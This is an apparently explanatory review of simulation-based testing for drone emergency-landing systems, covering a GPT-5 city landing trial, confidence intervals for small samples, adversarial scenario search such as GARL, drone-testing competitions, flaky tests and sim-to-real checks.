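In their text, Ortiz and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Gemini scored 95% or more across both scenes, but Gemini scored 90% in fog in the first scene. The difference is one landing, since each run counts for five percentage points. The fog result also doesn't show that GPT-5 copes better with fog, because two failures distributed at random among 40 landings would both fall on the same model about half the time. Mistral's six successes in 20 landings, however, are too few for chance to explain.

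Mistral's 90% in fog is odd because it had struggled in the same scene in clear weather. The fog may have hidden the roof texture that Mistral mistook for a wall. The team mentions no wind, so these runs tested image recognition in bad weather but not flight in it.

### Twenty landings across the city

For the city-wide trial, Ortiz and colleagues used GPT-5 with tightly cropped pictures, a combination that had never failed in the prepared scenes in clear weather. They chose 20 starting points with a Halton sequence, which spreads points over a map more evenly than random choice does, and limited each flight to 10 rounds.

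They judged 15 of the 20 landings safe, all of them on open rooftops. Of the other five flights, two ended on roofs crowded with air-conditioning equipment, two ended on highways, and one ran out of rounds. The safe landings took about 2.2 rounds on average.

In the flight that ran out of rounds, the model spent six rounds picking parts of the same highway and rejecting them on arrival because cars were passing underneath. It then tried a roof and rejected it twice because of pipes and other equipment. In the ninth round it approved a neighbouring roof, and the drone began to descend. In the tenth it refused to land because it wrongly detected two birds near the touchdown point. The team thinks it misread some pipes. The round limit then forced a landing.

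Whether that flight failed depends on the test oracle. Ortiz and colleagues call the last roof "otherwise clear", so the forced landing may have been harmless, and a rule based only on the landing spot might have passed the flight. A time limit of a few minutes would have failed it long before the birds.

The most informative flight in the study was a highway landing that took five rounds. GPT-5 first picked an empty stretch of road because the alternatives were cluttered. A car drove onto it while the drone was on its way, and the model correctly called off the landing at the second check. The road cleared, the model picked it again, and the drone descended part of the way. The road was still clear in the third round, but in the fourth another car arrived and the model called off the landing again. In the fifth round it picked the road even though a vehicle was in the picture. The vehicle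 drove off during the approach, and the drone landed.

With moving traffic, a road that was empty when the drone chose it could have cars on it by the time the drone arrived. The second check caught both cars that arrived during the drone's approach, but it only establishes that the road is empty in one picture, and even an empty highway is a bad place to land.

GPT-5's reasons in the first round included the risk of oncoming traffic. Ortiz and colleagues write that it overrode an explicit instruction to avoid highways, but the prompts they publish contain no such instruction. The prompts specify a flat surface clear of obstructions and people, a description that an empty highway can meet, and the prompt for the second check allows refusal only on clear evidence of danger. The team suggests that later prompts emphasise future traffic more. Until someone repeats the 20 flights with an explicit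 rule against roads, it is hard to tell how many of the failures came from the model and how many from its instructions.

### Waiting for an answer

GPT-5 took 25.8 seconds on average to reply. In that time a car covers 358 metres at 50 kilometres an hour and 716 metres at 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 3.8 seconds, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour still travels 52 metres in that time.

A faster model would only partly solve the problem, because landing takes even longer than the model's response. From 30 metres up, a camera with a 90-degree view sees 30 metres to either side of the point below it. A car at 50 kilometres an hour crosses that distance in about two seconds, so it can be out of view when the camera takes the picture and under the drone before any of these models has produced an answer.

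Each round also involves two questions, so if both take the average time, 2.2 rounds with GPT-5 add up to nearly two minutes of waiting, and 10 rounds add up to more than eight and a half minutes. Ortiz and colleagues consider all the response times reasonable because they are below 30 seconds. They may be reasonable for a drone with a suspicious GPS signal and a full battery, but probably not for one whose battery is failing.

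No simulated time would have passed during these waits if the team had paused the simulation while the model worked. The commands documented by Cosys-Lab allow this. Ortiz and colleagues do not say whether they paused it, but the five-round highway flight suggests they did not. The model rejected the occupied road in the first round, and the road cleared before the next choice while the drone apparently only hovered. Most of the time between those choices would have been spent waiting for the model's reply, so the cars were probably moving during the wait.

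How far they moved is less certain. The drone used the built-in autopilot, simple_flight, whose clock normally advances only when the simulator advances it, according to Cosys-Lab's *simple_flight*. On a computer that renders City Sample slowly, 26 real seconds could be fewer simulated seconds, which would give traffic less time to arrive. A log of the simulated time of each picture and reply would show how much simulated time passed.

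The autopilot also made the waiting easier. Ortiz and colleagues list GPS and motion sensors as the drone's position reference, but simple_flight uses the drone's true position, as it did in the CARLA-Air landing, so the drone can hover for 26 seconds without drifting. A real drone drifting at 20 centimetres a second would move about 5 metres in that time, enough to carry it off a small roof.

This matters because fake GPS signals are one of the emergencies the system is meant for. The team assumed that the camera, lidar and motors stay trustworthy, and it describes no simulated fault. In effect, the drone was healthy and knew its exact position during every landing. Repeating the trial with PX4, a false GPS signal and a weakened motor would be a much harder test and still wouldn't require a real flight.

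### How much 20 landings can show

Fifteen successes in 20 is 75%, but another 20 starting points would probably have given a different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate p in n runs, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 15 of 20, the interval runs from 53% to 89%. The trial is therefore compatible with a system that fails on almost half its landings and with one that fails on about one in nine.

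Even 20 successes in 20 landings can't rule out a true failure rate just below 14% with 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − q)²⁰, which is still about 5% when q is 14%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% at the same confidence takes 299 landings without a failure. With 2.2 rounds per landing and two questions per round, 300 landings would require about nine and a half hours of waiting for GPT-5, plus the flying time, so the model's slowness did not force the team to use such a small sample.

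The interval accounts for the random choice of starting points but not for errors in judging the landings. The people who built the system judged the landings themselves. They looked for obstacles, people and vehicles but give no measured limit for how much clutter makes a roof unsafe. Accepting both cluttered roofs would have raised the count to 17 successes (85%), while rejecting two more roofs would have lowered it to 13 (65%). The figure would be more trustworthy if the judges worked from written limits and didn't know which system had made each landing.

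The models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones have overtaken them, so their scores are out of date. The flaws in the test would still apply to a newer model. Even if it scored 20 out of 20 in the same set-up, it would have flown a fully working drone with perfect position data, in a city where its developers could adjust the instructions beforehand.

### Other landing systems and real flights

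Some other landing systems handle the highway problem with simpler tools. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (De la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses no language model. The software gives every patch of ground a risk score and keeps the highest score recorded there since the emergency began, so a road stays marked as dangerous after a car has driven past. A similar record could have led the drone in City Sample to rule out its highway after the first round.

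The researchers tested the method by moving a virtual drone through video of real cities, with 100 trials per condition. In one scene with moving traffic, 93% of the method's landings were safe, compared with 54% of landings at random spots, and the method's landings took 17 seconds on average. The larger number of trials narrows the confidence interval for the 93% to between 86% and 97%. The software that judged whether a landing was safe relied on the same kind of image labelling that the drone used to choose its site, so both could miss the same hazard. A road can also look safe before any car has appeared on it, and one of the team's illustrations presents a road without traffic as a valid landing spot.

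A map could provide information that is missing from the memory. In *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model overhead images of four possible sites and information about nearby places, such as schools and power lines. On 100 test cases from the German city of Potsdam, the model identified both the best and the worst site in 68% of cases with the information about nearby places and in 40% without it. Because the locations of roads and schools rarely change, the team suggests preparing a risk map before the flight, which would also save time in an emergency.

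The same study tested newer models than the City Sample trial did, though they are no longer the latest. Human annotators agreed with 75% of the Potsdam sites GPT-5.4 approved and 97% of those Claude Opus 4.6 approved, but Claude approved only about half of the sites the annotators considered suitable. In an emergency, that caution is useful only if the drone has time to keep looking for a site. These scores are based on still overhead images and did not involve any landings.

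Several pictures in a row can show movement that one picture misses. In *See&Say*, Ghazanfari and Wei (2026) had a vision-language model judge whether a delivery drone could safely drop a parcel, using 120 frames of real footage from suburban yards. The model was right 97.5% of the time with five frames at once and 95.8% with one. The difference is in the expected direction but amounts to about two judgements in 120. *Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) describes a method that accumulates evidence about each site from frame to frame, and tests it in a real laboratory and in the simulator Isaac Sim. A drone that accumulated evidence this way would be less likely to abandon a roof because of birds in a single picture.

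Response times have also fallen, mainly because developers give the language model less to do. In *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate that a remote model would take roughly 10 seconds to answer over their field radio, including about 8 seconds to send one image. They instead run a small language model on the drone's own computer. It determines how much clearance each type of object needs in about 0.8 seconds, and has to do this only once per type.

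In the Gazebo simulator, with a person walking near the landing pad, this raised successful landings from 34% to 96% of 50 trials. In an urban scene, the rate rose from 28% to 74%. Without a library of safety information to consult, the same small model landed successfully in only 6% to 12% of trials, worse than a planner with no language model. In a separate navigation test, one version of the system crashed three times in 20 runs and the other once, a difference Cai and colleagues describe as within noise.

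Real flights with such models have begun, although mostly for following directions given in everyday language. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, lists the sim-to-real gap and the difficulty of running large models on small onboard computers among the main obstacles. *OnFly* (Zheng, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports flying a quadrotor on four real tasks with an onboard model that chose each next target in 0.81 seconds. The quadrotor's speed was limited to 0.6 metres per second, so it travelled at most half a metre while waiting for each target. The paper gives no success rate for the real flights.

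*Fly as Instructed* (2026) reports six real flights. Two ended in landings, one on a blue box indoors and one beside a pole outdoors. The model takes about 92 milliseconds per decision on a workstation graphics card.

*OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials. The drone flew 300 times at 10 real sites, with all computation on board, following instructions such as to fly to one building and then turn towards another. A human observer counted 160 successes, or 53%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 59%. That interval is less than a third as wide as the one for the 20 landings in City Sample. Most failed flights went to the wrong landmark or turned too far. The drone did not have to handle an emergency or choose a landing site, and none of the other real flights tested an emergency landing in city traffic either.

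## Searching for the conditions that cause failure

Ortiz and colleagues spread their 20 starting points evenly over the city, without regard to where the drone was likely to fail. A tester looking for failures can instead use the result of each simulated flight to choose the conditions for the next. This usually finds more failures in the same number of flights, but the share of flights that fail then depends on the search method as well as on the drone.

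### The task as a formula

Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, define a simulated test by four parts: the system under test, its environment, its task and the test oracle. Most searches change only the environment. A list of numbers s describes it, such as the position of each obstacle, the density of the fog and the height of the sun. A common safety score is the smallest distance between the drone and any obstacle during the flight:

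m(s) = min over t of d(t, s)

Here d(t, s) is the distance to the nearest obstacle at time t. The task is to find the settings s, within an allowed set S, that make m(s) as small as possible. Without limits on S, a program could block the drone's route, and the test would show little about the drone.

A search for failures works better when it measures the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle than when it records only a pass or fail. Suppose moving a box one metre to the left cuts that distance from 4 metres to 3. Both flights pass, but the shorter distance shows that the search should try moving the box further left.

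Computing each value of m(s) requires a full simulated flight. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025), by Shrinah and Eder, reports that each flight takes several minutes in Aerialist, a test bench that runs the PX4 autopilot in a simulator. Testers therefore judge a search method largely by how many failures it finds in a fixed number of flights.

### Where the test oracle draws the line

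Researchers who test PX4's obstacle avoidance often count a flight as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. Under this rule, a drone fails even if it flies perfectly down the middle of a gap 2.8 metres wide, because it is only 1.4 metres from each side.

A threshold can also hide failures. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *GARL*, tested drones that land on a square marker 1.5 metres wide, and counted a landing as a failure if the drone came down more than 1.5 metres from the marker's centre. Their simulated drone was one metre wide, so a drone that landed 1.4 metres to one side would miss the marker completely and still pass. They chose the threshold partly because real GPS is typically accurate to about a metre, but the GPS in their simulation was exact. They also mention charging stations that need landings accurate to within 10 centimetres, for which this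 threshold would be far too lenient.

A drone's distance from obstacles doesn't measure how steadily it flew. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, simulated over 5,000 PX4 flights in Gazebo. In some flights the drone hesitated and swung its heading back and forth in front of a gap, yet stayed clear of the obstacles. An oracle based on distance passes such a flight, although the drone may have been close to failing. Depending on the dataset, 64% to 89% of unsafe moments followed erratic steering commands, and 50% to 74% of erratic episodes led to an unsafe moment. The researchers labelled flights by hand instead of relying on the 1.5-metre rule. Labelling by hand is more precise but too slow for an automated search, which needs a score after every flight.

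### Grids, random samples and guided search

The simplest way to choose scenarios is a grid, which tries every combination of a few values per setting. Two boxes with five settings each (width, height, two coordinates and a rotation) make ten settings. With five values per setting, the grid has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Liang and colleagues' computer ran 400 flights in about 11 hours, and at that speed the grid would take about 31 years. A grid is practical for one or two settings, such as wind speed and direction.

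The number of random tests needed to find a failure depends on the fraction of allowed combinations of settings that cause one, not on the number of settings. If 1% of the combinations cause a failure, 400 random tests have a 98% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to 33%. Random tests also cover more values of each setting. If only the fog matters, 400 random tests cover 400 fog densities, while the grid covers five.

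Evenly spread sequences, like the one Ortiz and colleagues used, leave smaller gaps than random points, but mainly when there are few settings. With ten settings, there are 1,024 combinations of "low" and "high", so 400 tests can't cover them all.

Guided search runs most of its flights with settings close to those that have produced the worst results so far. This works well if similar settings lead to similar distances, but poorly if nearby settings show no sign of a failure, as with a program that crashes only when two numbers are equal. The search may also keep finding the same weakness.

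### How GARL disrupts a landing

Liang and colleagues combined two kinds of guided search in AirSim. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, mixes and alters the best candidates in a batch, sets the conditions before each flight. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding useful actions, moves people, dogs and birds during the flight.

A search starts with a batch of random scenarios. Each is a list of numbers that set the weather, the sun's position, the landing marker's position, and the type, starting point and speed of each moving object. The drone flies to the marker's approximate coordinates, looks for the marker with its camera and tries to land on it. Every half second, a trained program moves each object up, down, left or right, or leaves it where it is. The program's only inputs are the positions of the object and the drone relative to the marker.

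After the flight, the genetic algorithm gives the scenario three scores: how far from the marker the drone landed, how long it took, and how much the scenario differs from the rest of the batch. It favours scenarios with high scores and makes new scenarios by swapping parts of their lists. It also changes individual numbers at random, choosing whichever of several candidate values is least like those already in the batch. The new batch then goes into AirSim, and the cycle repeats until 400 tests have been run.

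The program that moves the objects learns beforehand, in a simpler scene with one object and a fixed marker. At each step its reward is

R = A / V + c

where A is the marker's full area in the camera image, V is the area still visible, and c is 1 if the object hits the drone and 0 otherwise. The first term is zero if the marker is fully visible or fully hidden. An object that hides nine tenths of the marker therefore earns 10 points per step, compared with a single point for a collision. The training rewards blocking the camera's view much more than hitting the drone.

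### What GARL found

Liang and colleagues' industrial partners chose two maps modelled on real test fields. One, Court, has basketball courts with painted lines and concrete landing areas. The other, Lawn, is mostly grass. The team ran 400 tests per map on each of three landing systems and averaged the results over three repeats.

| Landing system | Failures on Court | Failures on Lawn |
|---|---|---|
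| Conventional image processing | 71.50% (286 of 400) | 42.75% (171) |
| Neural-network detector | 30.96% (about 124) | 38.25% (153) |
| The same detector plus a path planner | 20.60% (about 82) | 17.11% (about 68) |

The better detector helped much more on Court, where lines and tree roots can resemble a marker. On Lawn, most failures were collisions, which a detector can't prevent without a planner. GARL searched separately for each system's weaknesses, so the three systems did not face the same 400 scenarios. Running all three on one shared set would give a fairer ranking.

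The team then compared GARL with five other search methods on the system with the planner.

| Search method | Failures, Court | Failures, Lawn | Tests to find 10, Court | Tests to find 10, Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARL | 20.60% | 17.11% | 42 | 76 |
| Genetic algorithm alone | 14.25% | 9.23% | 73 | 113 |
| Trained objects, random conditions | 14.19% | 13.53% | 67 | 108 |
| Reinforcement learning during the flight | 12.75% | 5.94% | 104 | 141 |
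| Random | 9.37% | 8.52% | 205 | 112 |
| Reinforcement learning between flights | 2.25% | 2.13% | Not reached | Not reached |

Liang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 18.35%, which is the difference in percentage points between GARL and the worst method in the table. That method did much worse than random testing. GARL beat random testing by about 11 points on Court and 9 on Lawn, and it beat the next best method by about 6 and 4.

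GARL needs about 12 hours of training before its first use, on top of 12 hours for the 400 tests. In those 24 hours, random testing could run about 870 flights. At the failure rates measured for random testing, those flights would find about 82 failures on Court and 74 on Lawn, roughly as many as GARL. GARL only has to be trained once, so on later maps it would find more failures than random testing in the same time. Only the two methods with trained objects, GARL among them, made the drone collide with a moving object or crashed its planner.

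Liang and colleagues sorted the failures into five types: the drone landed on something other than the marker, failed to find the marker, hit a branch, hit a moving object such as a dog, or stopped because its planner crashed. The planner crashed when an object moved underneath the drone and the end of the planned path fell inside an obstacle.

They then looked for the same faults in a small real drone. Over a lakeside lawn, with the drone at 5 metres and a half-size marker, the detector missed the marker when a branch partly covered it. It also mistook a person in a black hoodie for the marker. To test the planner safely, they let the drone hover and compute a landing path without following it. A ball that moved across the depth camera's view did not appear in the depth data, similar to the simulated dog, which had barely registered. Moving a chair quickly under the drone triggered the same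 planner error as in AirSim.

The team did not try to reproduce the branch collision because it considered the test too dangerous. The other four checks are good evidence that the faults exist outside the simulator, especially the planner crash, which produced an identical error message. However, these checks staged similar situations rather than repeating particular simulated flights, and Liang and colleagues don't say how many attempts they made. The checks therefore can't show what share of the 82 failures on Court would happen in reality.

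### Surrealist and the drone-testing competitions

According to Birchler and colleagues, Surrealist (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) reconstructs the surroundings of a recorded real flight and replicates the flight in simulation. It then searches for harder versions of the same scene. The search is greedy, meaning that it keeps changes that bring the drone closer to an obstacle. It can get stuck if a box has to move away from the route before it can reach a more dangerous place on the other side. The search may never make that first move because it takes the box farther from the drone.

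Starting from a real flight lets the tester check the simulator against a recording. If the simulated drone doesn't follow the recorded path in the original scene, the tester has little reason to trust harder versions of that scene. Even if it does, the more the scene changes, the less the recording shows about whether the simulator is accurate.

Surrealist has been the baseline in a series of competitions for programs that generate drone tests. The goal of the 2026 edition at ICST, a software-testing conference, is to find obstacle layouts that make drones using PX4's avoidance system crash or stray far from their paths (ICST, *UAV Testing Competition*). The tests run in Aerialist, not AirSim. The missions don't include a recorded flight, so the results reflect Surrealist's search but not its ability to rebuild real scenes.

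Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, recalculated results from three editions on the three missions they share, and added their own tool. For 2026, each tool could simulate 100 tests per mission. Up to 20 of the tests it submitted for each mission were then simulated three more times. A test counted as confirmed if the average smallest distance was below 1.5 metres.

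| Tool, 2026 | Tests submitted | Confirmed as dangerous | Combined rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 159 | 43 of 56 | 5.50 |
| Shrinah and colleagues (added afterwards) | 146 | 58 of 60 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 300 | 21 of 60 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist (baseline) | 172 | 21 of 53 | 9.75 |

Intelligent-UAV-Gen ranked first despite having fewer confirmed tests because the ranking also rewards closer passes, shorter flights, fewer obstacles and more variety. Each test's score is divided by the square of the number of obstacles, so a test with four boxes scores a quarter as much as an equally dangerous test with two.

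Shrinah and colleagues' tool relies on a surrogate, a small neural network that predicts the smallest distance from the sizes and positions of two boxes. They trained it on 2,716 constrained random layouts, of which 265 (about 10%) were dangerous. The tool screens large numbers of layouts with the surrogate and simulates only the most promising. Of 900 layouts it simulated this way, 375 (about 42%) were dangerous.

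The 42% excludes the flights needed for training. Including them, the team ran 3,616 simulations to find 640 dangerous layouts, or 18%, which is still nearly twice the random rate. The network's predictions were also rough, with a typical error of 0.50 metres on the training mission and 0.71 to 1.46 metres on the competition missions, where the drone may pass the boxes more than once. An error of 1.46 metres is almost as large as the danger threshold, so the network is useful for choosing tests but can't replace the simulator.

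In the 2025 results, the best actual entrant on these missions was Shrinah and Eder's generator, which used random layouts and a rough path simulator about ten times faster than the full one. It ranked ahead of several more elaborate methods, although Shrinah and Eder were both on the team that recalculated the results.

*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) reports the organisers' ranking over six missions, with 200 simulations per mission. WOGAN-UAV, which uses a generative neural network, won with 53.69 points, just ahead of TUMB with 52.00. Surrealist came sixth of seven with 9.67. Scores varied widely between missions. TUMB scored 15.59 on one and 0.12 on another, so a ranking based on a few missions is a poor guide to which tool would work best on a new one.

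### Raising the wind until the drone fails

Sometimes a tester wants to know how much of one hazard a drone can withstand. *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents DroneReqValidator, which tests this using Unreal, AirSim and maps of real places. The user describes a mission, chooses the conditions and sets a maximum for the one they want to vary. If that condition is wind, the program runs copies of the scenario with stronger and stronger wind and reports which passed.

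The test oracle in *DroneReqValidator* (Zhang, Shivalingaiah and Agrawal, 2023) is a set of rules that the user sets in advance. These rules can cover collisions, departures from the planned path, distances between drones, landings outside safe spots and entry into no-fly zones. A flight fails if it breaks any chosen rule. This is more consistent than having someone watch the screen, but the program can't detect a danger for which nobody wrote a rule.

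Agrawal and colleagues used it to prepare a search-and-rescue demonstration at a beach. In one pair of simulated flights, the drone passed in a wind of about 23 miles per hour (10 metres per second) but failed at 30 (13 metres per second), blowing away over the lake. If both results are repeatable, the limit lies between those speeds. Three more flights, each in a wind halfway between the strongest in which the drone had passed and the weakest in which it had failed, would narrow the limit to within one mile per hour.

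A precise limit found in simulation may still be wrong for the real drone. The 1.5-kilogram example drone would need to tilt only about 8 or 9 degrees to hold its position in a 30-mile-per-hour wind, according to the drag formula used earlier. Whether a drone blows away in that wind depends on its shape, its weight and the limits in its autopilot. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator will miss some faults if its physics differ considerably from those of the real drone. Map errors can also cause false alarms. Zhang and colleagues found that elevation data from two sources sometimes disagreed, which put simulated drones below the ground.

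### Modelling the chance of a safe landing

A search for the smallest distance returns the worst flights. A statistical model can instead estimate the chance of success for any setting, including untested ones. *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (Rasul and Yoon, 2026) does this for a simulated air vehicle that uses a camera to find a helipad in CARLA. The researchers varied how the detector's training images were scaled and brightened, then flew 10 landings for each setting. A landing succeeded if the vehicle came within 4 metres of the pad's centre horizontally and 3 metres of the right height.

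Ten landings reveal little by themselves. Even 10 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate of 72%, by the Wilson interval. The model therefore assumes that similar settings have similar success rates and pools their results. It gives each setting a hidden performance score with an estimated value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), and converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1. The next setting to try is the one with the largest value of

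μ(x) + 1.5 · σ(x)

This rule favours settings with a high estimate or high uncertainty. A setting with an estimate of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.6 scores 1.5, which ranks it above one with an estimate of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1, which scores 1.15. A tester looking for failures could reverse the rule and try the setting with the smallest μ(x) − 1.5 · σ(x).

The model estimated the best detector's success rate at 87% (95% interval 75% to 95%) after 30 settings at clear noon, and at 82% (70% to 91%) after 40 settings on a clear night. The intervals overlap so much that the best detectors may well perform equally in both conditions. But successes were rare among the settings tried at night, so a poorly chosen detector probably performs worse at night than at noon. Rasul and Yoon did not test rain, fog or wind, which a tester would have to include in x to map success across weather.

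### When identical runs differ

Two simulated flights with the same settings can end differently. Khatiri and colleagues studied PX4 flights and traced this to randomness in the sensors, the avoidance software, the path planning and the simulator. The differences matter most in borderline scenarios, where the drone passes a test in one run and fails it in the next, making the test what software engineers call flaky.

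Small delays are enough to cause this. If a slow frame delays one camera image, the image shows a box from slightly closer. When the routes to the left and right are about equally good, that can change which one the planner chooses, and the two flights end up metres apart.

The order in which the computer runs its programs can have the same effect. In Zhang and colleagues' stress test with 20 drones, the processor switched between tasks so rapidly that the whole simulation slowed and the graphics card was mostly idle. Under such a load, the delay before each command probably varies from run to run. The lockstep procedure described earlier removes some of this variation, but a camera program that runs on its own clock can still fall behind.

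Shrinah and colleagues' results give a rough rate of flakiness in Aerialist. For the 2024 comparison, their tool simulated each layout once and kept those in which the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box. When 60 of the kept layouts, chosen at random, were each simulated three more times, seven of them (12%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 22%) were not dangerous on average.

Other tools fared worse. In the 2026 results, Surrealist submitted 79 tests for one mission, and none of the 20 that were simulated again was confirmed. Flakiness may explain only part of this, since a tool can also submit tests that never met the 1.5-metre rule.

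Searching makes flakiness worse because it picks out results that were extreme by chance. If a drone passes 2 metres from the obstacle on average in each of 100 scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres between runs, it will pass closer than 1.5 metres in about 11 of them when each is run once. If the tester repeats those 11, only about one will produce such a close pass again.

Rerunning only the failures does not catch dangerous layouts that happened to pass. Of the 2,716 random layouts, 2,451 were not dangerous in their single simulation. If 3% of those were dangerous in a second run, that would add about 74 to the 265 dangerous layouts already found. The true share is unknown because nobody reran them.

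The number of repeats a tester needs depends on the question. If a scenario fails one time in five, three runs have a 49% chance of including a failure, five have a 67% chance, and it takes 14 to reach 95%. Estimating the failure rate of one borderline scenario to within 10 percentage points takes nearly 100 runs. A sensible compromise is to run every scenario once, then use most of the repeats on scenarios with results close to the threshold.

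Averaging the results of repeated runs can hide a failure. If a drone passes an obstacle at 0.1, 2.4 and 2.6 metres in three runs, the average is 1.7 metres and the scenario counts as safe, although the drone almost crashed in one run. The competition organisers avoided this in 2024 by simulating each test five times and awarding points for each run separately.

A simulator that gives the same result every time shows only one way the flight could have gone, so testers should both record the random seed and change it between repeats.

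### Why 40 failures in 400 tests is not a 10% failure rate

The number of failures found depends heavily on the search method. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, 400 tests of the same landing software on the same map produced about 9 failures with one method and 82 with another, even though the drone was no more dangerous in the second case.

As in the earlier example with gusts, the raw count also doesn't reflect how common each condition is in real flight. Suppose a dog runs to the marker in 200 of 400 simulated landings, and the drone fails in 40 of those 200 and in none of the others. If a dog reaches the marker in one real landing in 1,000, dogs cause a failure in 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.02%, of real landings. The raw count of 40 failures in 400 landings would suggest 10%.

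The real failure rate could still be much higher than 0.02%. There were no failures in 200 landings without a dog, but the true rate for those landings could be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. Nearly all real landings are of this kind, so they largely determine the overall failure rate, yet the search has barely tested them. Methods for estimating the probability of rare events can correct for a search's uneven sampling of scenarios, provided the tester knows how common each scenario is in real flight.

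The 20% failure rate with a dog is also doubtful if a program steered the dog towards the worst possible spot, as GARL does. The 40 failures may come from fewer than 40 faults, because a genetic algorithm builds new scenarios from ones that already caused failures, so many may be near-copies. Varied scenes don't guarantee varied failures. Shrinah and colleagues' tool had the most varied obstacle layouts in the 2026 comparison, but its flight paths were among the least varied.

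A search may also move towards conditions that can't occur. AirSim's weather settings are independent, so a search can combine heavy snow with a dust storm. Liang and colleagues limited each weather effect to 15% of its full strength, which rules out extremes but not odd combinations. If a program draws rain, snow and dust evenly and independently within that limit, all three exceed a third of the limit in 30% of scenarios. Their search did not vary the wind, although strong wind is far more common than snow mixed with dust.

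The competition rules exclude some impossible tests by requiring that obstacles stand on the ground, do not overlap and leave the drone a possible route. But the obstacles are still plain boxes over 10 metres tall, and few real places look like that.

An implausible scenario can still uncover a real fault. GARL's simulated dogs follow a drone's landing path more persistently than any real dog would, but the planner crash they caused also happened with a real chair. After a search finds a failure, the tester can weaken the conditions one at a time and rerun the flight. A fault that still appears with light rain and an ordinary dog is urgent, while one that appears only in heavy snow and dust together can probably wait.

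## Whether simulated failures recur in real flights

An engineer will probably change a drone's software if it crashes in simulation, and may let the real drone fly if it passes. Either decision could be wrong if the real drone behaves differently. The direct check is to fly the same mission with the same software once in the simulator and once for real, in conditions as similar as possible.

### Four outcomes of a matched pair

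| | Real flight fails | Real flight passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated flight fails** | Both fail: the simulator exposed a real fault | False alarm: engineers may repair something that works |
| **Simulated flight passes** | Missed failure: the drone crashes without warning | Both pass: the simulator was right to clear the flight |

Suppose a team runs 1,000 pairs of simulated and real flights. Four pairs fail in both settings, two fail only in simulation (false alarms), ten fail only in reality (missed failures), and 984 pass in both. Four of the six simulated failures recur, a fairly good 67%, but the simulator caught only four of the 14 real failures, or 29%. Most published tests can estimate only the recurrence rate, because they start from failures already seen in simulation.

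A false alarm wastes an engineer's time and may make the drone more cautious than necessary. A missed failure is more dangerous because people rely on the simulated pass when deciding to fly. To count the ten missed failures in this example, the team would have to fly all 994 missions that passed in simulation, and nearly all of those flights would be uneventful.

Good safety practice makes it even harder to count how many simulated failures recur in real flights. Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser (2024), in *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS*, recommend running each test in order of increasing realism, from single components through simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests to real flight. Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024), in *HIFuzz*, follow a similar order and repair each fault before the test moves outdoors. This protects people and drones, but because only the repaired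 software is flown, the flight can't show whether the original failure would have recurred.

Many studies include no real flights. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) covers only software-in-the-loop tests of a drone that navigates without satellite positioning, and leaves real forces, stalls and motor delays untested. Shrinah and colleagues report 58 of 60 tests as confirmed, but only by rerunning them in the same simulator, which is evidence that the results are repeatable but not that the danger is real.

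Another approach is to start from known faults and identify the conditions that reproduce them. *Avis* (2021) does this for 44 reported bugs in how autopilots handle their sensors, about a third of which had serious symptoms. Only 47% of the 44 were reproducible with the default environment and hardware settings. Some of the others depended on wind or humidity, and some appeared only on a particular new aircraft. A tester who keeps the simulator's default settings could miss about half of these bugs, however many flights they run.

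### A landing system tested in simulation, on hardware and outdoors

Schroder, Deng and colleagues (2025) followed one system through all these stages in *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems*. They built three versions of the system, which lands a drone on a printed square marker. Version 1 found the marker with conventional image processing and could not avoid obstacles. Version 2 used a neural-network detector and a planner that accounted for only nearby obstacles. Version 3 kept the detector but stored every obstacle it detected in a 3D map and planned routes around them.

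The researchers built ten AirSim maps of rural, suburban and urban areas and ran ten scenarios on each, half of them in bad weather. In every scenario, the drone took off, flew to an approximate GPS position, looked for the right marker among decoys and tried to land. For the hardware-in-the-loop tests, they moved Version 3 to a Jetson Nano, a small companion computer with 4 GB of memory, and kept the simulation running on a powerful desktop.

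| Version and test | Successful landings | Collisions | Poor landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, software-in-the-loop | 24.67% | 71.33% | 4.00% |
| Version 2, software-in-the-loop | 42.00% | 48.67% | 9.34% |
| Version 3, software-in-the-loop | 84.00% | 3.33% | 12.67% |
| Version 3, hardware-in-the-loop | 72.00% | 14.00% | 6.00% |
| Version 3, real flights | No rate given | No rate given | No rate given |

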